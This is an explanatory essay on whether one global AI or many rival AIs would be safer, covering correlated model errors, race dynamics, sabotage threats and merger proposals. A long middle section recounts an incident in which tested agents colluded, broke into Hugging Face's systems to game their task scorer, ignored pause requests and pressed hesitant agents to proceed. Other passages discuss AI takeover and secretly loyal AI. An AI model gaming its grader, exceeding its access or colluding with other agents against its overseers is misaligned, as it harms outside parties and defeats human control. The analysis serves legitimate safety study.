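Identical copies of an AI have an advantage over human colleagues because they will make the same choice if they receive the same information and nothing random enters the process. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a copy that can count on the other to choose as it does only has to compare joint care, worth 6, with joint racing, worth 5, so it should take care. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. But the copies may not need it. If both only want a disease cured, neither minds which of them finds the cure, so they have no conflict to resolve.

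Copies can have opposing aims, however, if those aims depend on whom they work for. Suppose a company trains an AI to get the best deal for whichever client it represents. If one copy is told to represent the buyer of a house and another the seller, the two will bargain against each other even though they are identical.

Copies could also diverge because they have different memories. One that has spent a year working for a hospital and one that has spent a year working for an insurer will have seen different evidence, so they may disagree about the facts even if they agree about what is good. Further training divides copies more because it changes the model itself. After one copy has been trained to find security flaws and another to sell software, they are two different systems. If the operator then keeps and copies the versions that perform best, Hendrycks's three conditions for natural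 selection all hold inside what is nominally one AI.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested copies under this kind of selection. Every agent in a group ran the same language model and started with 10 units of a resource. The researchers instructed each agent to finish with as many units as possible. In each round, they paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount given. The donor saw some information about the recipient's reputation. The better-performing half of the group survived into the next generation, and new agents based their strategies on those of earlier agents.

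Generosity makes a group richer in this game. If two agents have 10 units each and one gives everything to the other, they have 30 between them instead of 20. But each agent does best by receiving gifts and never giving. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which in turn did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs of the same model. So being copies of one another was not enough to make the agents cooperate, because cooperation also depended on the model and on chance.

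In other experiments, agents cooperated when their owners were supposed to be competing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices for rival firms and kept them above the competitive level without being told to. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Earlier pricing programs could also learn to keep prices high, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. A language model can start work in a new market from written instructions. If copies of one AI set prices for every shop, customers might therefore see little price competition, even if each copy was told to maximise only its own shop's profit.

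The 2024 experiments used simple games and models that are now long out of date. An accident provided much richer evidence about how copies of a 2026 model treat each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly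 available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face's systems to find information about the automatic scorer that graded their tasks, rather than to harm the company. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents, but METR did not have time to check these results in detail.

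The attack was also pointless. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, so they were trying to disguise it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the answers days earlier. Hundreds of them acted on the same mistake, which is a danger with copies even when they don't compete.

They cooperated readily, although they had different tasks and no permission to work together. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and accepted instructions from agents that acted as coordinators. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the others. One had a very large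 budget left but ended its run early after others urged it to. METR noticed no agents free-riding by leaving the generally useful work to others.

In a prisoner's dilemma, one would expect each agent to protect its own chances and benefit from the others' sacrifices. But some agents had little to lose because they thought their own scores were already beyond saving. Training may also explain much of the cooperation. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed communication. If so, another developer's copies might cooperate less.

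The agents also interfered with each other's work. Some ignored requests to pause, and one found that someone had changed shared work it relied on. Another proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender. Most of these problems look like miscoordination rather than conflict, because the agents had much the same goals.

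Cooperation didn't make the agents more careful about outsiders. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part, but agents with such doubts rarely stopped. OpenAI describes one agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI considers the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals a cause of the incident.

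Some details of this account may be wrong. METR had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. METR also found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

Even so, the incident shows that agents from one developer, nearly all copies of one model, can cooperate on a large scale and still do harm without being provoked by a rival's AI. A single global AI is supposed to consist of copies under one control, but OpenAI developed these agents and still did not control them. This was one test with reduced safeguards, so it can't show how often copies would behave like this in ordinary use.

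Having one organisation in charge did not ensure that the right people knew what was happening, either. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. But OpenAI reports that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed, and the tests resumed within days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before one of OpenAI's security alerts led the company to discover what the agents had been doing.

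## What happens if the single AI or its controllers go wrong?

Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out because it ran its own systems and didn't need anyone's permission. If one AI ran everywhere under one authority, there might be no outsider who could do the same.

Bostrom recognised this danger in his essay on the advantages of a singleton. He wrote that a state can turn bad too, but if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation does. In a divided world, several things limit the damage from a bad state. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, and some may intervene or invade. Some of its people may emigrate, and inventions may reach it from abroad. More successful countries also give its citizens a model for reform or revolution. All of these correctives require other states, so none would be available under a bad singleton.

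They are unreliable even now. North Korea has survived for more than 75 years beside a much richer neighbour. But East Germany ceased to exist little more than a year after thousands of its citizens left through Hungary in 1989.

Comparison also matters when an AI has no harmful goals. Suppose a single AI advises every hospital in the world to use the second-best drug for a common illness. Doctors might never discover the mistake, because no hospital would be using the better drug. If several AIs gave different advice, doctors would eventually notice that some hospitals had better results.

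Bostrom also says that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, whose disadvantages might outweigh the benefits of coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous if its opponents were still strong, though he adds that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

### Learning from failure

Another argument for having many AIs is that people seldom solve a hard problem without first getting it wrong. If many AIs have similar power, a flaw in the first needn't decide the future, because its developers can find out what went wrong and better AIs can replace it. A flawed AI with no equals might be able to prevent its own replacement, so its builders would have to get its goals right the first time.

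Language models show how hard that would be. In 2015 almost nobody working on alignment expected anything like GPT-4, and most of their research doesn't obviously apply to it. If they had needed to write a method for aligning it without seeing it or any of its predecessors, they would almost certainly have failed. But within a few years of working with earlier models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

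A single project could learn in this way too, by testing weaker versions before it built one strong enough to resist correction. But a weak AI may behave well only because it can't get away with misbehaving, so the tests might reveal little about what a much stronger one would do. Developers in a multipolar world would have the same problem with their strongest AI, but somebody else might be able to stop it.

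Goertzel's rules for his AI Nanny, such as its deadline for handing over control, were meant to allow correction. They would help if the AI misunderstood economics, say, but not if it had a flaw that affected its willingness to obey them. It is therefore safer to keep some of the power to correct an AI outside it.

But the argument from repeated tries works only if people survive the failures. If each new AI had an independent 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving five of them would be about 33%.

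### One AI or five

The same arithmetic applies to AIs that exist at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI has a 20% chance of failing badly. A world with one AI then has a 20% chance of catastrophe. In a world with five, the chance depends on how many must fail to cause a catastrophe and on whether they tend to fail together.

| Relationship between the five AIs | One failure is enough | Three must fail together |
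|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 67% | 6% |
| They partly share their flaws | 48% | 11% |
| They all share the same flaw | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 67%. The 6% is the chance that three or more fail. The middle row is based on a 40% chance that the five behave like a single AI, all failing or all working, and a 60% chance that they fail independently.

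Five independent AIs are more than three times as dangerous as one if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, but more than three times as safe if three must fail. If all five share the same flaw, they are as dangerous as one.

How many AIs would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe depends largely on how easy attack is compared with defence. If one of five AIs released a highly contagious virus, it might cause a catastrophe without any help, and the other four couldn't undo the release. An AI that tried to seize the world's power grids would be easier to stop, since the other four could repair the software it was attacking and help people switch off its computers. Societies contain many criminals without collapsing, because most people obey the law and one criminal can do only limited damage.

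The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that in computer security, attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, but defenders may gain it as spending rises. If a program has ten unknown flaws and each side finds one, there is only a 10% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found, so the attack succeeds 90% of the time. If the defender repairs nine, an attacker that has found one succeeds only 10% of the time. Once the defender has repaired all ten, the attacker can't get in this way however much it spends. Four AIs working together might find all ten, but the attacker could still choose a hospital or waterworks whose software nobody had repaired.

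### If most AIs are unsafe

If at least three of five AIs must fail to cause a disaster, having five is safer than having one only if each AI is more likely to work than to fail. If each had a 60% chance of failing, the chance that at least three would fail would be 68%, so five would be slightly worse than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless argue that many AIs would probably be safer than one even if most of them were misaligned.

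They imagine that each new AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. All the AIs in their argument seek power and can improve themselves until they are superintelligent. If one of them defeats the rest, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be aligned, so people will have some powerful advocates. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. In a conflict between two evenly matched AIs, even weak human support could decide the winner.

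But having many AIs also makes the outcome depend less on luck. Suppose there are 100 AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If five aligned AIs are enough to protect humanity, its chance of survival is about 98%. If 20 are needed, it is about 0.2%, compared with 10% for a single AI. So in this thought experiment, many AIs are safer than one only if a small minority can protect people from all the others.

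Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for a multipolar world tentative, mainly because the AIs might fight each other. Humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, even if many of them were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such a war were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer.

The other difficulty is that they treat each AI's alignment as independent of the others'. That would be reasonable if success depended mostly on accidents during training. But if it depends on whether researchers have found a method that works, nearly all the AIs might be aligned or nearly all misaligned. A hundred AIs trained with the same faulty method could then be no safer than one.

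### Do rival AIs make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same ordinary mistakes, though nobody can measure how often superintelligent AIs would fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

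More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. This may be partly because the questions that strong models still get wrong tend to be misleading. Whatever the cause, this similarity is a problem for oversight. The same paper found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that asks a rival's AI to check its own may therefore get a more lenient check than it expects.

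Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

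The effective number of votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, and five were equivalent to about two. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The middle row of the table above uses nearly the same correlation. In that row, when three AIs must fail, five are still safer than one but lose much of their advantage.

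Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how similarly the models think, because Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief about the events.

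Studies of computer code test more directly whether several AIs are safer than one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined programs by majority vote. Using five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than it would if they failed independently.

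In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, each tested on a million cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures.

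The human programmers had often failed together too. Ron and colleagues trace many of the agents' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. So AIs from separate companies may not be independently aligned. If all the companies tell their AIs to act in humanity's interest, the AIs may misunderstand the instruction in the same way.

It may be possible to choose AIs that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to compare the writing of 38 models. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. After allowing for how often each character appeared, the least similar pairs of models had about half as much correlated failure on other tests as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made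 almost no difference. The overall relationship was modest, but a regulator could use a test like this instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent.

All these studies concern wrong answers and faulty programs. Two AIs that make the same mistakes in arithmetic might still have different goals, and a conflict between them could prevent either from taking over. Or they might share a dangerous goal that no arithmetic test would reveal. So the studies are good evidence that rival AIs are less independent than they look, but they can't provide the correlation needed for the table.

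### The cost of one source of advice

Reliance on very few models already creates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls single points of failure, because a fault in one model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once. With a single global AI, a fault could affect everyone who uses AI. A single authority could avoid that extreme by licensing several differently trained AIs and requiring important decisions to go through more than one.

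Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. But if all 20 firms had used the same ranking, they would have rejected the same 75%. Some of those applicants would have been unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom the model ranked too low would also have got no interviews.

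A shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list. If it ranked the remaining candidates itself, it might notice someone the algorithm had underrated.

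Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms prefers to use it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the harm comes from both firms using the same algorithm. The harm disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, and it may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. The stronger objection to a single AI is that its rare, serious errors would reach everyone.

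### If the controllers go wrong

An AI that does exactly what its controllers want could be worse for everyone else than one that sometimes refuses. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI operated the weapons and ran the ministries, a coup leader would need help from far fewer people.

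In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The leader of a country or company could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to the leader rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which might pass them on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than any other at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

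A single AI would increase all three dangers. Plotters would need to corrupt only one system, and its controllers would automatically have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Investigators looking for a secret loyalty would have no equally capable AI to help them except copies of the one under suspicion. Davidson and his co-authors recommend independent audits and shared access to powerful AI, both of which require people outside the controlling group.

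Having several AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent a coup, though. With five companies, any of the five chief executives might try to seize power. Having more companies increases the danger if one company's AI is enough to overthrow a government, but reduces it if the other four can detect the attempt and defend the government. The two columns of the table therefore apply to ambitious people as well as to faulty AIs.

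A successful coup might also be much harder to reverse than in the past. In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have been vulnerable when a leader died and a less committed successor took over. Comparison with freer and richer countries also weakened belief in them. A world government could remove that comparison, and new technology might help with surveillance or keep leaders alive longer. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand.

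AI could remove the problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Computers can store exact copies in many places and use them to correct errors, so an AI serving a dictator's goals would not have to grow old or gradually change those goals. They claim only that this would be possible, and they assume that no outside power interferes, a condition that a single global AI would come close to guaranteeing.

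A dictatorship with a 2% chance of ending in any year would last 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.01%, the average would rise to 10,000 years. Bostrom suggested that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton prevent every internal challenge and so last forever.

### Could a singleton stay democratic?

Bostrom responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could make its decisions. A superintelligent machine could limit itself to a few basic tasks, such as keeping the peace, and be almost unnoticeable in daily life. It could also preserve different societies in different regions. If one region's schools or economy failed, people there could learn from the others or move away.

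Such a design would restore several of the ways a divided world corrects mistakes, but only for mistakes made within a region. All the regions would still depend on the authority above them. Software engineers use a similar design when they isolate the parts of a system so that a fault in one can't spread. The small central program that enforces the separation must then be correct. The developers of one such program, seL4, proved mathematically that it does what its specification requires. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification of what a world authority should value, let alone prove that an AI meets it.

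A multipolar world can also be oppressive. If two states each have one powerful AI, neither rules the world, but each government has unrivalled power over its own citizens. Emigration helps those citizens only if their own state lets them leave and the other lets them in. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century arose among rival states and often used foreign threats to justify repression. Competition between states therefore does little to protect people from their own governments unless power is also divided within each state.

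The same is true of a democratic singleton. If a government loses an election and refuses to leave office, workers may strike, soldiers may disobey and other countries may impose sanctions. A singleton would have no other countries to fear, and it would have little to fear from workers or soldiers if AI did most of the work and controlled the weapons.

Something else would have to make election losers leave office. One possibility is an AI that obeys a major order only if at least three of five separate institutions approve it. If each institution independently had a 20% chance of being controlled by people who wanted to abolish elections, the chance that such people would control three or more would be about 6%. If one party appointed the heads of all five, that chance could be 20%, the same as for a single institution.

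## How could many AI projects become one?

Requiring several institutions to approve an AI's orders would help only if somebody set up those institutions before the AI took charge. Whether anybody could do that depends on how the world gets from many AI projects to one. One project might defeat the rest, a government might merge its own country's projects, several governments might build one together, or the AIs might make a deal among themselves. If getting to a single AI involves a race, that race will create the danger the single AI is supposed to prevent.

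### Winning outright

To defeat the rest, a project would need a decisive strategic advantage, and a head start doesn't always provide one. A head start gives a larger advantage when AI is improving faster. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is four months ahead. If capability doubles every month, the leader is four doublings ahead, so it is 2⁴ = 16 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only a third of a doubling ahead, so it is about 1.26 times as capable. In general, the leader is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as its rival.

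| Capability doubles every | A four-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| week | more than 100,000-fold |
| month | 16-fold |
| four months | 2-fold |
| year | 1.26-fold |

In these figures, capability is a single quantity, such as the amount of useful research a project's AIs can do in a month. A project that can do 16 times as much research isn't necessarily 16 times as powerful.

Monthly doubling would probably require AIs to take over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

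But several things could slow the process down. If training each new version takes three to six months, a project with a four-month lead is about one version ahead. New chips and power stations take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI is. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. If the doubling time lengthens from one month to four as the projects advance, the advantage from a four-month lead shrinks from 16-fold to 2-fold once both projects have reached the slower stage.

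The leader must also turn its capability into power before the others catch up. The quickest way would probably be to break into their computers and delete their models, or corrupt the models without anyone noticing. However, the others would have their own AIs defending those computers. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than four months.

Rivals can also combine against a leader. If strength simply adds up, a leader 1.26 times as strong as each of three rivals could beat any one of them, but together they would outweigh it by more than two to one. It would take 17 rivals to outweigh a leader 16 times as strong as each of them. The leading companies now seem to be months apart rather than years, so none is likely to win outright unless AI starts improving much faster than it has so far. But that could happen, and a developer might not know in advance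 whether its own lead would be decisive.

Better computer security makes it harder for a misaligned AI to overpower the others, but also for a well-aligned AI to overpower misaligned ones. Anyone who fears any single winner has a reason to keep up with the leader, even with no hope of beating it, because a small lead is less likely to be decisive. Keeping up would make a takeover less likely, but it would also make the development race closer, which increases the danger in several of the models described earlier.

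### The effect of expecting one winner

A company can accept being a few months late if coming second means losing only some of its market, but not if it means that somebody else rules the world.

The RAND game from the first section roughly illustrates the difference. When c, the harm from a catastrophe, was 3 and the loser still gained 2, two countries could settle on taking care if they trusted each other. If each instead expects the loser to end up at the winner's mercy, an outcome worth −10, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other country does, unless c exceeds 5. This is true even if the countries are wrong to believe there will be one winner.

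Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three ways in which an American attempt to win could go wrong:

- **The United States might lose.** At most one country can win, and the most reckless one may get there first.
- **The race might start a war.** It would encourage armies to automate their decisions, including perhaps nuclear ones. Nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, so two countries might each go to war expecting to win. A country that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack while it still could. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.
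- **Everyone might lose control of AI.** A race leaves less time and money for research on alignment, and makes it harder for the rivals to do that research together.

The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is new, and Rendall and colleagues consider it potentially far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials who consider defeat intolerable might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control.

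Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its powerful chips. They think the story of a race is spread mainly by Americans, some of whom work for companies that benefit from it. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American rush to build superintelligence first could prompt China to start competing. However, their evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public, which might look the same even if China had a secret project.

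### Sabotaging the leader

Countries that expect to lose everything may try to stop the leader instead of catching up with it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains the great powers. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tries to become the sole owner of superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. It should therefore expect them to disable the project before it is finished. They could use increasingly severe methods:

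1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished AI is disappointing. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme in a similar way.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.
5. Rivals threaten other things that the state values.

The state could put its data centres underground, but they would take three to five times as long to build, and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage them during construction.

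The RAND game shows how reliable the threat of sabotage would need to be. With c at 1, a country that races alone gets 7, against 6 if both take care. If successful sabotage brings its chance of winning back to one half, racing alone yields only 5, so the threat deters it if sabotage works more than half the time. But if losing is worth −10 instead of 2, sabotage must work more than 80% of the time. A country is therefore hardest to deter when it believes that the winner will take everything.

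According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These show that sabotage can slow a project, but in each case only one side sabotaged the other's programme, so they are poor evidence that mutual threats would keep the peace. If only one state could sabotage the rest, it might stop their projects and finish its own, in which case the threat of sabotage would help produce a single AI.

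Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that projects may become very resistant to hacking and other secret sabotage. Missiles would then be the only credible threat, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. They think either might take that risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. So the threat may be least convincing early on, when minor sabotage would be enough, and most convincing later, when carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

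To manage the standoff carefully, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states say clearly which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and agree not to fortify them. They call their approach the Multipolar Strategy because it is meant to keep any one project from winning. It would delay superintelligence without producing a single AI if it worked, but if it failed, the attempt to win would have led to attacks between nuclear powers.

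### Merging one country's projects

A government could also merge its own country's developers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up, recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. This would replace competition among domestic companies with one national project, but other countries could still compete with it.

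Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that merging Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the merged project might still compete, and the government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, such as the chance to expose a rival's faults or to look more responsible by publishing safety research. To be worth doing, the merger would therefore have to be better than several well-regulated companies, not just better than an unregulated race.

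Merging the American companies' AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. If a merger pooled the companies' chips and lengthened the American lead from six months to twelve, the project could spend six months on safety and still be as far ahead as before. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

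The effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the strongest motive to steal the project's AI. The government could also help several separate companies protect themselves.

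Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other Western company would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and none would sell AI of similar quality. The project would also be closer to the president than several companies would be. Its designers could limit its powers and let private companies sell services based on its models, but the project could later reverse these policies. Companies that compete have to sell access to their best models or lose business, and a monopoly would not face that pressure.

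Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but insists that nobody should be confident either way. The conclusion depends on how likely misaligned AI is to take over, which Forethought puts below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger removes two points of risk and adds five, but if it starts at 50%, the merger removes ten and adds five. People who agree about a merger's effects may therefore disagree about whether to merge because they start with different estimates of the takeover risk.

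The best case for a merger assumes that the risk of that kind is high. If five companies must each decide whether a new AI is safe enough to run, the least cautious one decides for everybody, whereas a single project makes the decision once. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would also provide time for safety. He thought the United States could use part of that lead to do extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself, then use its strong position to oversee an international safety agreement. Merging the companies would be one way to get a larger lead.

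This plan requires China to wait while the United States builds something that could overpower it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait. A huge computing complex in the American desert would be visible from space and open to attack, and many of the best researchers who could staff it would be Chinese nationals. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington would have to care about alignment once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. The plan looks safest if China isn't racing, but a national project to overtake China might persuade it to start.

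Forethought disagrees with people who favour designing a merger now because they think one will happen anyway. Training costs may reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second developer could still cover that cost with half the market. Governments can also work with several contractors, as they do for weapons. To limit how far other developers fall behind, a government could make the leader sell them models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best.

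Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more gradual merger led by the United States with its allies. The second phase would be a pilot project. In later phases, the partnership would expand based on the results, absorb the remaining projects and then make agreements with adversaries. A pilot could reveal serious problems while separate projects still existed. But adversaries would see the partnership growing before they knew what it would offer them, so they might respond by racing.

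### Building one project together

A joint project could avoid this problem by including the main rivals from the start. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would give one facility the sole right to develop advanced AI. Any state could join. Members would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a certain size. They would also check on one another and keep AI chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

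The facility would operate under tight security and off the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would move on to stronger models. Otherwise, they would wait for a breakthrough. No lawful competitor could overtake them while they waited, so MAGIC tackles the development race more directly than a national merger does. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also proposes that the consortium help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

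But the proposal doesn't explain how members would vote or why the countries with the best AI would give it up. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility. They also accept that security might require many members to obey the ban without access to the most advanced research. Those members would have to trust the insiders with the world's only advanced AI.

The computing limit would also need frequent revision. In 2023 they suggested banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations outside the consortium, which would rule out models much smaller than today's best. As methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less computing, so the consortium would have to lower the limit and inspect more computers over time. Rendall and colleagues expect people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which a ban on large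 training runs would not prevent.

Other proposals call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of equipment too expensive for most countries to build alone. Some of these plans would add a public laboratory to the existing competitors, while others would give it a monopoly. CERN is a better model for the first kind. It publishes its results and does no military work, and it has never had to stop anyone from building a rival particle accelerator, because the cost deters most of them. Several companies can already afford to build advanced AI, so a monopoly would have to stop them.

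The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for a monopoly. It would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI consortium could face the same objection if the leading country wanted to keep its own models until everyone else had complied.

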